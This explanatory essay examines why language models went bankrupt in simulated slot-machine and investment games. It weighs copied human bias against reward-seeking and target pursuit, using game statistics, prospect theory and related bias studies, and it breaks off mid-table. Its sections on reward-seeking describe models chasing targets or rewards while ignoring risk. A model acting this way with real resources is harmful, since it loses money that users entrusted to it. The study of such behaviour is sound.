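# Why language models make risky bets in simulated gambling: copied human bias, reward-seeking or a tendency of their own

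## What is the dispute about?

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text and that companies then tune to follow instructions. Researchers have begun to study how these models handle risk by letting them gamble with pretend money. In one experiment, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a simulated slot machine that loses money on average. When the models could choose their own stakes, between 5% and 72% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. Their paper, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, interprets this as a sign that the models had internalized human gambling biases. The results could also mean that the models were pursuing a reward, had a taste for risk that owes little to human gamblers, or were bad at arithmetic.

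The experiment tested six small or older models. Four are commercial: Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The other two, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, are available for anyone to download. New tests are needed to establish whether the results hold for current systems.

### One game

Each game starts with $100. In each round the model either stops and keeps its balance or places a bet. A bet has a 30% chance of winning, and a win pays three times the stake. Otherwise the model loses the stake. In half of the games the experimenters set the stake at $10 (fixed betting), and in the other half the model chooses it each round (variable betting).

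The expected value of a bet is its average result over many repetitions. Here a dollar brings back three dollars 30% of the time and nothing 70% of the time, so the average result per dollar staked is

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10

which is a loss of ten cents. That figure stays the same whatever the size of the bet, the balance or the results of earlier rounds, because the machine has no memory. No clever schedule of bets can get around it. Over a whole game,

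expected final balance = $100 − 0.10 × (expected total staked)

and the only way to bring the second term down to zero is to stake nothing. A player who cares only about expected money therefore stops before the first round. The models' results track the formula fairly well. Under variable betting Claude 3.5 Haiku staked $483 per game on average, far more than its starting money because it kept betting what it won, and it lost about $52.

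Bets with the same expected loss can differ in variance, which is how widely the results spread around the average. Ten bets of $10 and one bet of $100 both cost $10 on average. The single bet leaves the player with nothing 70% of the time, while the ten small bets do so less than 3% of the time, because all ten have to lose. The freedom to choose the stake therefore has a large effect on the risk of bankruptcy, even though it doesn't change the odds.

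Economists describe attitudes to such spreads in terms of risk aversion. A risk-averse player prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, a risk-neutral player is indifferent, and a risk-loving player prefers the gamble. Since the slot machine costs money on average, risk-averse and risk-neutral players should both walk away without betting. A player who bets must therefore like risk, have a goal other than expected money, or be mistaken about the odds.

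### The human patterns

People play real slot machines on similarly bad terms, and psychologists have described several habits of thought that keep them playing. An example prompt in the 2026 version of the paper can illustrate these habits. In it, the player has won a $10 bet, then lost bets of $15, $20, $15 and $15, and has $55 left.

- *Loss chasing* means continuing or raising bets in order to win back losses. The player might now stake $25 because a win would lift the balance back above $100. Henry Lesieur described the pattern in *The Chase* (1984), and the American Psychiatric Association counts it among the diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder.
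- The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that a win is due after a run of losses. The chance in the next round is still 30%. Lee and colleagues take the idea from Toneatto's 1999 work on how problem gamblers think.
- *Hot-hand belief* runs the other way: a player on a winning streak expects to go on winning. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky studied it in 1985 in basketball, where people expect a player who has just scored to score again.
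- Ellen Langer gave the *illusion of control* its name in 1975. It is the belief that one can influence an outcome that depends on chance. Our player might notice that the only win came from the smallest bet and conclude that small bets win more often.
- Under the *house-money effect*, which Thaler and Johnson described in 1990, people treat winnings as free money and risk them more readily. After the first round the balance stood at $120, and the extra $20 could feel like someone else's.

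These labels are perhaps too easy to apply to a record of bets. The gambler's fallacy can explain a bigger bet after a loss and hot-hand belief a bigger bet after a win, so together they can explain almost any increase. Loss chasing is also hard to identify because its definition includes a motive, and a game log contains only stakes and results. In 2025, Lee and colleagues measured it as the share of losses after which the model raised its bet, whatever the reason.

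The models' written replies offer some evidence about why they bet. In one game GPT-4o-mini wrote that "a win could help recover some of the losses", staked its remaining $80 and went bankrupt. The wording is hard to read as anything but loss chasing, but it doesn't establish whether that reasoning produced the bet or merely accompanied it. In 2026 the researchers counted such expressions across all six models, but they caution that the count measures wording and that no human raters have validated its keyword rules.

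### What the researchers claimed, and how the claim shrank

The disputed claim is about training, which has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people and presumably including casino stories, betting advice and accounts of addiction. In post-training, developers tune the model on instructions, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for good results. A habit of risky betting could come from either stage, or post-training could strengthen or weaken a habit learned in pretraining.

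The September 2025 abstract said that language models can internalise human-like biases "beyond simply mimicking training data patterns". The conclusion of the same text went further, attributing "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level" to AI systems. The researchers based these claims on the similarity between the models' bets and those of human gamblers, and on an experiment in which replacing some of Llama 3.1 8B's internal features changed how often it stopped playing.

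Press reports repeated the claim with little qualification. ReadWrite, a news site, quoted a version of the abstract without the word "can", in which models "internalize human-like cognitive biases". *AI Gambling Bot Study Shows Risks Of LLMs*, an article on a gambling website, listed the internalising of human biases as a finding, alongside the observation that models tend to bet until they are broke. Anyone can check the bankruptcies in the game logs, but the claim about human biases is an interpretation of what the logs record.

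The 2026 version is more careful. Lee and colleagues now use "addiction-like" as a description of behaviour only, with no suggestion that a model suffers from anything resembling a disorder. They also treat their ability to predict risky bets from the model's internal activations as correlational evidence. A correlation of this kind can show that information about risk is present inside the model without showing that the information drives the bet. (The footer of this version names NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference, though a footer is not a confirmation of acceptance.)

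The two versions differ in their results for Llama as well as in their wording, though the bankruptcy rates for the four commercial models are the same in both. In 2025 the researchers reported 211 bankruptcies in 6,400 Llama games, about 3%. In 2026 they report bankruptcy in 72% of Llama's games under variable betting and in less than 1% under fixed betting, which would average roughly 36%. The 2025 experiment on Llama's internal features started from the older set of games, so a reader should ask why the two sets differ so much before relying on it.

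### Three explanations

According to the *human-text explanation*, the betting reproduces biases that the model absorbed from what people write about gambling and risk. The base prompt in the 2026 version places the model at a slot machine in a casino, and later prompts report the number of consecutive losses. In stories that begin this way, the gambler rarely cashes out. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly might bet again for that reason alone.

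The *reward-seeking explanation* is that models make risky bets because they pursue a reward or a target and give too little weight to the risk of losing everything. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a general form of this idea, based on a premise from behavioural economics that decisions go wrong when the pressure to optimise favours immediate rewards over long-term accuracy. Post-training could create such pressure because it rewards models for results.

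An instruction in the prompt could have the same effect during a single game. Some of the slot-machine prompts contain a goal prompt, which tells the model to set its own target balance, or a reward prompt, which tells it to maximise reward. A model that has set a target of $200 cannot reach it by stopping at $100, but a single $50 bet has a 30% chance of getting it there. Betting is then a sensible way to pursue a badly chosen goal. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these prompts push models towards "goal-oriented optimization". That remark is in tension with their claim about human biases, because a model chasing a target can lose its money without committing the gambler's fallacy.

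According to the *internal-tendency explanation*, a model makes risky bets because it has a stable tendency to take risks across games and wordings, whatever the origin of that tendency. If this is right, a model that bets recklessly on a slot machine should also lean towards risk in an investment game with different rules and no mention of a casino, even without instructions to chase a reward.

### Origin and present form

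The three explanations don't all answer the same question, so they aren't necessarily rivals. The human-text explanation is about where the behaviour came from, and the internal-tendency explanation is about what form it now takes inside the model. Reward-seeking can answer either question, depending on whether it means a history of rewards in post-training or the pursuit of a target during the game.

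The answers can be combined because they address different questions. Someone who grows up among people who distrust banks may come to distrust banks too. The attitude is fully hers even though she learned it from others, because it guides her in situations her family never discussed. A language model could likewise pick up loss chasing from human writing and end up with a general disposition to raise its bets after losses, so that the bias is both copied and internalised.

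Post-training might teach a model to seek high scores, and this might affect its bets only when a prompt mentions rewards. Gambling stories would contribute little to this habit, and it would not be stable across different wordings of the prompt. A model might also learn a gambler's role from human text and play it when a prompt describes a casino but not when it describes a pension fund.

The 2025 claim was mistaken because it was about where Llama's bets came from, while the experiment on the model's features could at best show how it produces them. "Internalised" describes the present form of a behaviour, but "mimicking training data" can describe either its form or its origin. Evidence that the same internal features govern betting in many situations would count against mimicking in the sense of repeating stock phrases on cue. No amount of such evidence would count against the model having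 learned the behaviour from human text, because whatever a model does passes through its internal features, including whatever it learned by copying.

The two questions also require different experiments. Researchers can study the behavior's present form by varying the game and the wording, or by intervening on the model's activations. They have to compare models with different training, or the same model before and after a stage of training, to study its origin. Similarity to human gamblers is weak evidence on its own, since a model that pursues a target and a model that imitates gamblers may both raise their bets after a loss.

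### Plain failure with the odds

All three explanations assume that the risky bets are more than a failure of arithmetic, and that assumption needs checking. To stop betting for the right reason, a model needs to have the odds, calculate that they are unfavourable, and act on the result. It can fail at any of these steps without a bias or a liking for risk.

In many games, the prompt may not have given the model the odds. Lee and colleagues built their prompts from a base text and five optional additions, which gives 32 combinations. According to the 2026 version, one addition states the payout, another states the win rate, and the base text contains neither. Only 8 of the 32 combinations include both, so in three quarters of the games the prompt lacked the information needed to calculate the expected value. The 2025 appendix, however, prints a base text that already contains both numbers.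 The later account makes more sense, since the two additions would otherwise be almost redundant.

Supplying the numbers helped only a little. In the four models that the researchers analysed, prompts with both figures had more bankruptcies overall, but they also contained more additions on average, and bankruptcy rose with the number of additions. Among prompts with equal numbers of additions, those that stated both figures had a bankruptcy rate about 5 to 8 percentage points lower, though most of the losses remained.

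The researchers then added an instruction saying that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. In games where the models could choose their stakes, up to $70 a round, bankruptcies fell from 32 to 2 in 100 games for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15 to none for Gemma 2 9B. Failure to work out the odds seems a plausible explanation for these two models' earlier bankruptcies, but the instruction was also a strong hint to stop, and they may simply have followed it. Llama 3.1 8B still went bankrupt in 47 games out of 100, down from 82. Failure to work out the odds is unlikely to fully explain those 47 bankruptcies, because the prompt had already given the answer. The model may have failed to act on a conclusion it was given, or it may have one of the tendencies that the three explanations describe.

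## Are the models repeating what people write about gambling?

The human-text explanation has two versions that are easily confused. In the *story version*, the model bets because it is continuing a gambler's story that the prompt began. In the *bias version*, pretraining on human writing gave the model a general, human-like way of handling risk, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't involve gambling.

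If the story version is right, the betting should depend on the scene. It should weaken when the same gamble is described in dull financial language, and it should change when the prompt contains a different sort of story, such as one about a player who bets carefully. If the bias version is right, the scene should make little difference. The model's choices should match those of real people, including in settings unrelated to gambling, and models with the same pretraining should share the bias even if developers tuned them on different data. Both versions could be true of a single model if it has a general bias that a casino scene makes worse.

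### Taking away the casino

Lee and colleagues also gave the six models a game titled "Investment Game", whose prompt doesn't mention a casino. It lists four options. Three are risky and lose 10% of the investment on average, with different variances, while the fourth returns the money and ends the game. The models still lost everything fairly often, so the word "casino" isn't necessary for this behavior. Without a goal prompt, bankruptcy rates ranged from 6% for GPT-4.1-mini to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

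The investment game and the slot machine differ too much for a comparison of their bankruptcy rates to be strong evidence for or against the story version. With fixed and variable betting combined, five of the six models went bankrupt more often in the investment game, which would count against the story version. Only Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt less often (7% against about 36%), which would count for it. But the investment prompt lists the odds of every option, and its fixed stakes go as high as $70, whereas the slot machine's fixed stake was $10. The researchers found that the largest permitted stake was the strongest driver of bankruptcy in the investment game.

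There is also some doubt about which slot-machine prompt the models received, because the two versions of the paper print different base texts. The 2025 text, which is probably not the one used, mentions a slot machine but no casino. It addresses the model as an autonomous agent and asks for "rational and strategic" decisions. If the models did receive this text, they lost their money despite being told to be rational, which is harder to explain as continuing a gambler's story.

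### What human gamblers do after wins and losses

Records from real gambling sites differ from the stereotype of the gambler who doubles the bet after losing, and the models need to be compared with those records.

In 2025 Lee and colleagues reported that the four commercial models raised their bets more often after wins (up to 22% of the time after five straight wins) than after losses (7–10%), and were also somewhat more likely to keep playing after wins. They wrote that this replicated human research and cited *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino* (Zhang, Rights and colleagues, 2024). That study measured how long people took to return to a gambling website after a losing or winning visit, using 1,909,681 sessions by 15,544 people on British Columbia's provincial platform. On most games, people came back more slowly the more they had lost and more quickly the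 more they had won. A model in the slot-machine experiment can't come back another day, so the experiment has no equivalent measure. The similarly titled *Within-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino* (2024) would have been a closer match because it covers bet increases and quitting during a visit.

*Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) provides human data to compare with the models' bets. It analysed more than 10 million rounds by 2,713 players of *Mystery Arena*, an online dice game with stakes of €0.25 to €20 a round. The outcome depends mostly on chance, although players have some influence over it. After a win, players were less likely to stop, and they raised their stakes. Losses had neither effect, but after a loss players placed their first dice of the next round sooner, which the researchers read as a possible urge to carry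 on. Heavy and light gamblers behaved alike, except that wins and losses affected the speed of heavy gamblers less. Banerjee, Noël and Chen (2025) have since studied longer streaks of outcomes, and Lee and colleagues also reported the models' bets by streak.

The four commercial models therefore match these players in direction on both stopping and stakes. Speed can't be compared because the slot-machine experiment has no equivalent of a hurried click.

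The match on stakes may be weaker evidence of copying than it looks. A player who always stakes 10% of the balance will bet more after every win and less after every loss, even without believing in hot streaks. With $100, the player stakes $10. A win raises the balance to $120 and the next stake to $12, while a loss lowers them to $90 and $9.

In the 2026 version, Lee and colleagues looked instead at the bet ratio, which is the stake divided by the balance before the bet, and the order reversed. The rate of increases was 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. But if a player with $100 always bets $10, the bet ratio rises from 10% to 11.1% after a loss and falls to 8.3% after a win. The same bets can therefore look like win chasing or loss chasing, depending on the measure. Only the dollar measure is comparable with the stakes that Chen and colleagues measured in euros.

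The human evidence is also mixed. Chen and colleagues list earlier studies in which people bet more after losing and others in which they bet less. A laboratory study by Imas may explain the difference. People in it took more risk after a loss on paper, but less after the money had changed hands. In three studies of simulated gambling, people with more severe gambling problems played for longer, but recent wins and losses had no effect on when they stopped. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that some language models keep playing whatever happens, while others escalate after wins. Because human gambling behavior varies so much, a model is almost certain to resemble some human pattern.

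Under variable betting, Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 769 slot-machine games, and in 320 of these it lost everything on its first bet. Chasing losses or wins, the gambler's fallacy, hot-hand belief and the house-money effect all depend on earlier results, so they can't explain these 320 bankruptcies.

What people write about gambling may also differ from what gamblers do. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* describes a survey of 10,838 Australian internet gamblers, in which those who reported chasing losses were more likely to hold irrational beliefs about gambling and spent more time and money on it. Loss chasing is presumably common in memoirs and advice columns as well, but the stakes in the *Mystery Arena* records didn't show it. A model that had simply absorbed what people write about gambling should raise its stakes mainly after losses, but the four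 commercial models did the opposite when stakes were measured in dollars. This is only weak evidence against the human-text explanation, because people also write about lucky streaks, and because staking a fixed share of the balance would hide some loss chasing.

### What the models write

The models' written reasoning does sound like gamblers' talk. Lee and colleagues took 23 expressions from Llama's responses and searched for them in the slot-machine replies of all six models. They include expressions about recovering losses ("win back", "recoup"), patterns and streaks, wins that are "overdue" or have supposedly become more likely, and new or raised targets.

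The most consistent result was for talk of recovering losses, which appeared in more games under variable betting than under fixed betting in five of the six models. Game length could explain some of this, because a longer game gives a model more chances to use one of the expressions. But when the researchers counted only decisions made right after a loss, a difference of 5 to 18 percentage points remained in five models.

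Talk of patterns changed much less consistently across models. Under variable betting it rose in four models and fell in two, by 2.3 points in Gemini and 6 points in Llama. Talk of changed odds also rose in some models and fell in others. Gemini and Llama went bankrupt most often, and being free to choose their stakes raised their bankruptcy rates sharply, from 3% to 48% in Gemini's case. If a belief in patterns drove those losses, we would expect both models to talk about patterns more under variable betting.

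No human raters have checked the keyword rules, which may misclassify some of the researchers' own examples. After three straight losses, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster" and then argued against doing so, but the word "recover" is enough to put this reply in the loss-chasing group. In another game, the same model proposed to recover its losses gradually with $5 bets, the smallest stake allowed. Claude 3.5 Haiku described three losses in a row as a potential "cold streak", which could equally be a reason to stop or to bet.

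Any count that includes talk of targets will rise almost automatically under the goal prompt. The researchers therefore wrote a second list of thirty expressions, based on the constructs behind questionnaires about gambling beliefs and with no category for goals. Gambling talk measured with this list still increased under the goal prompt in every model, by between 4 points in Llama and 45 in GPT-4.1-mini. However, the list treats phrases such as "my strategy" and "my plan" as signs of an illusion of control, so a model that wrote "my plan is to stop at $120" would presumably be counted as showing one.

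Even a perfect count of the talk would not show whether it affects the bet. A model that has learned from many gamblers' stories might produce both the talk and the bet because both belong in such stories, so removing the talk might not change the bet. The state of the game could also produce both. When the balance is low, a model has losses to talk about recovering, and its next loss is more likely to end the game.

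Sometimes what a model writes doesn't match its bet. In a game from the 2025 version, GPT-4o-mini had $260 and a target of $400 that it had set itself. It wrote of "a balance between risk and reward" and then staked all $260. It won, staked the resulting $780 in the next round, and went bankrupt. A winning bet of $70 would have brought the balance to exactly $400, so neither the prudent wording nor the target explains the size of the stake.

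### Putting a story in the prompt

A more direct test of the story version is to give the model a story and see if it follows. Lee and colleagues included in the prompt a sample game in which the player either bets cautiously or keeps raising the bets. The models then played with stakes of up to $70. Three commercial models played 100 games with each sample under each type of betting, and two models with downloadable parameters played 200.

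| Model | Betting | Bankrupt after cautious sample | Bankrupt after escalating sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | fixed | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | variable | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | fixed | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | variable | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fixed | 13% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | variable | 21% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed | 20.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | variable | 81.5% | 82% |

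Gemma 2 9B, the other downloadable model, almost never went bankrupt with either sample game. Of the six pairs of results from commercial models, only Gemini's under variable betting differed clearly. The gap was 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 18 to 43), so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a separate run with no sample game, Gemini went bankrupt 32% of the time, which is between its two results here, though comparing separate runs is only a rough guide.

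The Gemini result comes with a complication. Both samples contain a mistake: after a win, the balance they show is one stake too high. In the real game a winning $20 bet adds $40 to the balance, since the player pays $20 and receives $60. The sample adds the full $60. A model that took its payouts from the sample, and assumed a 30% chance of winning, would calculate the average result per dollar as

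0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.20

which is a gain of 20 cents, when the real machine takes 10. The winning bet is $20 in the cautious sample and $40 in the escalating one, so the false extra profit is twice as large in the escalating sample. Gemini may have copied a reckless player, or it may have drawn a sensible conclusion from wrong figures.

The other results give the story version little support. The two GPT models continued to play safely after reading about a player who kept raising the stakes. Their rates were too low to fall any further, but they could have risen. Llama read about a cautious player and still lost everything in four out of five games under variable betting. If these models were only continuing the text they were given, the stories should have affected their play more.

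These results give little evidence about whether the models learned a human bias in pretraining, because the experiment changes the prompt but not the training. It tests whether a model copies what it has just read. A bias from pretraining might be too firm for a single sample game to shift, which would explain Llama's near-identical rates. The rates would also be expected if Llama's betting didn't come from human writing at all.

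### Where biases come from in training

Comparing the six slot-machine models doesn't help find the origin of a bias, because they differ in size, developer, pretraining and finetuning all at once. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a controlled experiment on two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They finetuned each model on the instruction dataset its developers had used and on the other model's, a swap they call cross-tuning. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 cognitive biases in every resulting model.

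Most of the measurements compare a neutral question with a version that adds a nudge. In the test for anchoring, the pull of a number one has just seen, the neutral question asks what level of resources to allocate. The other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score between −1 and 1, where a positive score means a bias in the human direction. Many of the scenarios come from working life, such as a decision by a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company. A casino setting can't have caused the biases that appear in those scenarios, so the experiment is relevant to the explanation that models copied human bias.

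Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. They used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well each model fits its assigned group. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. They found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned.

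A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a good deal. Individual biases also varied from one training run to the next. The researchers averaged the scores from their three runs with each model's original dataset and compared them with the scores of the version that the original developers had tuned. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Results like these are weak evidence about whether a particular model has a particular bias because of its pretraining.

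Tuning also affected the biases. An earlier paper by Itzhak and co-authors had found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models than in their untuned counterparts. In the new experiment, the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 after its original tuning and fell from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo. The researchers think pretraining creates a latent bias and tuning makes it visible. In cases like OLMo's, the untuned model's score doesn't show such a bias directly. The researchers infer it because most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive after the datasets were swapped.

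People tend to overvalue certainty, but OLMo's negative score indicates the opposite tendency. If that tendency does come from pretraining, then pretraining can produce the reverse of a human bias. The experiment therefore supports pretraining as the source, but not imitation of people. It also can't separate the effect of pretraining from the other differences between OLMo and T5, including their architectures.

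The experiment is also limited as evidence about gambling because its tests use self-contained questions, whereas a slot-machine game is a series of bets with a changing balance. The researchers varied only the instruction data, not the training on rewards or people's preferences, which is where the bias would come from if the reward-seeking explanation were right. Their results make it somewhat more likely that any betting bias in the models comes from pretraining, but they can't show that text about gambling caused it.

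### Human-like choices from arithmetic alone

A language model may not need text about gambling to reflect how people choose between gambles. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a tiny language model of about 10 million parameters only on one million equations of the kind used to calculate expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They then used the model's internal representations of gambles in a regression to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in earlier experiments.

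The trained model's representations explained 70.8% of the variance in people's choices in a dataset of about 13,000 problems, and 65.5% in a smaller one. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's standard account of how people depart from expected value, explained 51.5% and 54.2%. An untrained copy of the network explained 21.0% and 28.4%, which indicates roughly how much the regression could explain without the training. The trained model's representations of amounts and probabilities were also distorted roughly as prospect theory describes, with losses counting for more than equal gains.

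The training data did reflect human life to some extent, because the researchers gave the numbers in the equations realistic frequencies, based on English phrases about probability and on debits from British bank accounts. But equations with evenly spread numbers did nearly as well, at 69.3% and 63.2%, so the realistic frequencies can't have contributed much.

This result is limited because the arithmetic model never chose a gamble. The regression learned from human choices how to weigh the model's representations, so human behaviour came in at that stage. Zhu and colleagues also excluded trials in which people saw the outcomes of their choices, so the experiment didn't test chasing. Even so, it weakens the inference that a model that resembles people learned to do so from what people write. Part of the resemblance could come simply from handling probabilities and amounts.

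The same paper includes a result that doesn't fit the bias version well. The researchers asked Llama 3 70B, an older and much larger relative of the Llama model in the slot-machine experiment, to choose between gambles described in words. Its choice probabilities explained 14.2% and 8.3% of the variance in people's choices. A regression fitted to predict people's choices from the model's internal representations explained 66.2% and 55.7%. So the model, which was trained on a vast amount of human text, contained information that could predict human choices, but it didn't choose as people do.

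There is another problem for the bias version, which is that ordinary human attitudes to risk don't favour this slot machine in the first place. Prospect theory can show this. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of x has the value −λx^α, where λ measures how much more heavily losses weigh. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

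w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Zhu and colleagues list typical human estimates: λ is about 2.25, α lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values of γ, a 30% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.318, and a 70% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.588.

A first bet of $10 either gains $20 or loses $10. With α at 0.9, the possible gain is worth 0.318 × 20^0.9, or about 4.7, and the possible loss counts for 0.588 × 2.25 × 10^0.9, or about 10.5. Because the loss outweighs the gain, a typical person who knew the odds would keep the money. The same is true for any other stake and any value of α in that range.

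The answer changes once the player is behind. Suppose the balance has fallen to $50 and the player still measures gains and losses from the original $100. Stopping locks in a loss of $50, with a value of −2.25 × 50^0.9, or about −76. A $25 bet either restores the full $100 or leaves the player $75 down. Its value is −0.588 × 2.25 × 75^0.9, or about −64, so betting looks better than stopping.

A bias copied from people in general would therefore produce players who rarely start betting but chase their losses. Under variable betting, however, the models placed at least one bet in most games, from 82% for GPT-4o-mini to 99.9% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the prompts left out the odds, which may explain some of these first bets. People who go to casinos aren't typical, and a model playing the part of one would also start betting, so the story version explains the first bet better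 than the bias version does. But a model that took the prompt as an instruction to make money would bet too, even if it had learned nothing from gamblers.

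## Are they pursuing reward without aversion to risk?

Indifference to risk can't explain the betting by itself, because a risk-neutral player who knows the slot machine's odds stops before the first round. The reward-seeking explanation therefore needs another ingredient, and there are at least five candidates:

- a positive taste for risk, strong enough that the model will pay for it
- a target, such as $200, that the model can't reach by stopping
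- wrong beliefs about the odds
- exploration, where the model bets in order to learn odds that the prompt leaves out
- a failure to act on what the model knows

These predict different patterns of betting, so the size of the stakes and the effects of different prompts can help to tell them apart.

### A taste for risk

Economists describe a taste for risk with a utility function, which converts an amount of money into the value a player puts on it. Suppose a balance of x dollars has the value x^γ. A player with γ = 1 is risk-neutral. With γ above 1, the second hundred dollars matters more than the first, and gambles become more attractive. Staking everything on the slot machine triples the balance 30% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing, so it beats stopping when

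0.3 × 3^γ > 1

which is true when γ is above about 1.10. This is a fairly mild taste for risk. A player at the threshold would give up about $106 in cash for an even chance of $200 or nothing.

A slight liking for risk could therefore explain why a model bets, but only if it bets the largest amount allowed. When γ is above 1, the value of a single bet curves upward as the stake grows, so the best stake is either nothing or the maximum. A player who stakes everything and wins has $300, and the same calculation leads it to stake everything again. It eventually goes bankrupt, 70% of the time on the first bet.

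Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to this pattern. Its average stake under variable betting was about $45, the highest of the six models. Since 30% of bets win, its 320 bankruptcies on the first bet suggest that it staked its whole balance at the start of about 460 games, a third of those in which it bet at all. When Lee and colleagues limited the stake to $30, Gemini bet $27 on average.

The other five models don't bet like risk-lovers. Their average stakes ranged from about $11 to $24, although they could have staked everything they had. When the researchers fixed the stake at $70, which a player who enjoys risk should have welcomed, GPT-4o-mini refused to play in 64% of games. When it could choose any stake up to $70, it played every game and bet about $21 a round.

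Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. With a fixed stake of $70, it usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it could choose a new stake each round, up to the same limit, it bet about $31 at a time, played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games. For someone who wants a wide spread of results, many moderate bets are more expensive than a few large ones because they add up to more money wagered.

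### Playing for a target

A target changes the calculation. Suppose a player wants $200 and regards any smaller amount as failure. Stopping at $100 is then certain failure, so even a bad bet is an improvement. The player's chance of success depends heavily on the size of the bets:

| Way of betting | Chance of turning $100 into $200 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| $5 every round | about 11% | about $780 |
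| $10 every round | about 26% | about $480 |
| Just enough to reach $200, or the whole balance if that isn't enough | about 45% | about $106 |

The last column explains the differences. A player who always finishes with either $200 or nothing has an average final balance of $200 times the chance of success. The average final balance is also $100 minus ten cents for every dollar staked. Players who stake less in total therefore succeed more often, though their chance of success could reach 50% only if the game were fair.

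In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats the one in the last row, which they called bold play, when every bet has the same unfavourable odds and the player can stake any part of the balance. Someone who must reach a target in a losing game should try to do so in few rounds, because each extra round loses money on average.

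Bold play can look like loss chasing. If a win pays a profit of twice the stake, a player who has $150 and wants $200 needs to bet only $25. If that bet loses, the player has $125 and needs to bet $37.50 to reach $200. If that loses too, the player has $87.50 and bets $56.25. The stake rises by half after each loss, and its share of the balance rises from 17% to 30% to 64%. Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by the rise in this share, the bet ratio, after a loss, so they would score this player as a heavy loss chaser. Yet the player has no false beliefs about luck and is doing the best anyone can to reach $200.

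This makes it harder to infer a human bias from rising stakes. Under the goal prompt, a model might raise its bets after losing because it has correctly worked out that it needs larger bets to reach its target. That explanation fits less well when a bet is larger than the model needs, as with GPT-4o-mini's $260 bet.

Bold play also requires the player to stop on reaching the target. Starting from $100, a player who raises the target every time they reach it has about a 20% chance of getting to $400 and about a 9% chance of getting to $800, and is certain to lose everything eventually. In the investment game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200, where a player with that fixed target would have stopped, and said it would now aim for "at least $500 to provide a substantial buffer".

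How often models raised their targets depends on the counting method. In their main count, the researchers treated phrases such as "reach $150" as targets and found raised targets in 11–17% of investment games without the goal prompt and 48–50% with it. In a stricter count, they included only amounts that the model explicitly called a goal or target, or said it would aim for. By that count, the four commercial models raised targets in almost no games without the goal prompt, but in 37% of games with it, or 29% when the reward prompt was also present. All four also raised targets more often with the goal prompt when the researchers counted only targets raised after the balance had reached the old one.

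The goal prompt may cause some of this. The printed slot-machine example comes after five completed rounds, but it still includes the instruction to set a target first and omits any earlier target. A model that has to name a target when it already has $200 will naturally name a larger sum. In the investment game, however, the prompt showed the previous round's target, so the models had the information they needed to keep to it.

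### The investment game

The slot machine has only one kind of bet, so a large stake there could come from a taste for risk or from an ambitious target. The investment game offers several kinds. Lee and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the following options:

| Option | Chance of a payout | Payout per dollar invested | Average result per dollar | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest gamble | 10% | $9.00 | −$0.10 | $2.70 |
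| Middle gamble | 25% | $3.60 | −$0.10 | $1.56 |
| Mildest gamble | 50% | $1.80 | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| Exit | 100% | $1.00, and the game ends | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The four commercial models chose from a similar menu. All three gambles lost money on average, and the riskiest had the same expected loss as the least risky.

As with the slot machine, only a risk-lover or a player with a target has a reason to stay. A risk-lover should take the riskiest gamble, since it costs the same as the mildest and its outcomes vary much more. The mildest gamble is never the best choice for a player with a steady attitude to risk. A player might still choose it to reach a target just above the current balance, but it is poorly suited to an ambitious one. With a fixed stake of $10, the riskiest gamble turns $100 into $200 about 37% of the time, while the mildest does so at most 7% of the time.

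The models' results differ a great deal:

| Model | Bankrupt without goal prompt | Bankrupt with goal prompt | Riskiest gamble without goal prompt | Riskiest gamble with goal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% | 35.8% | 51.4% |
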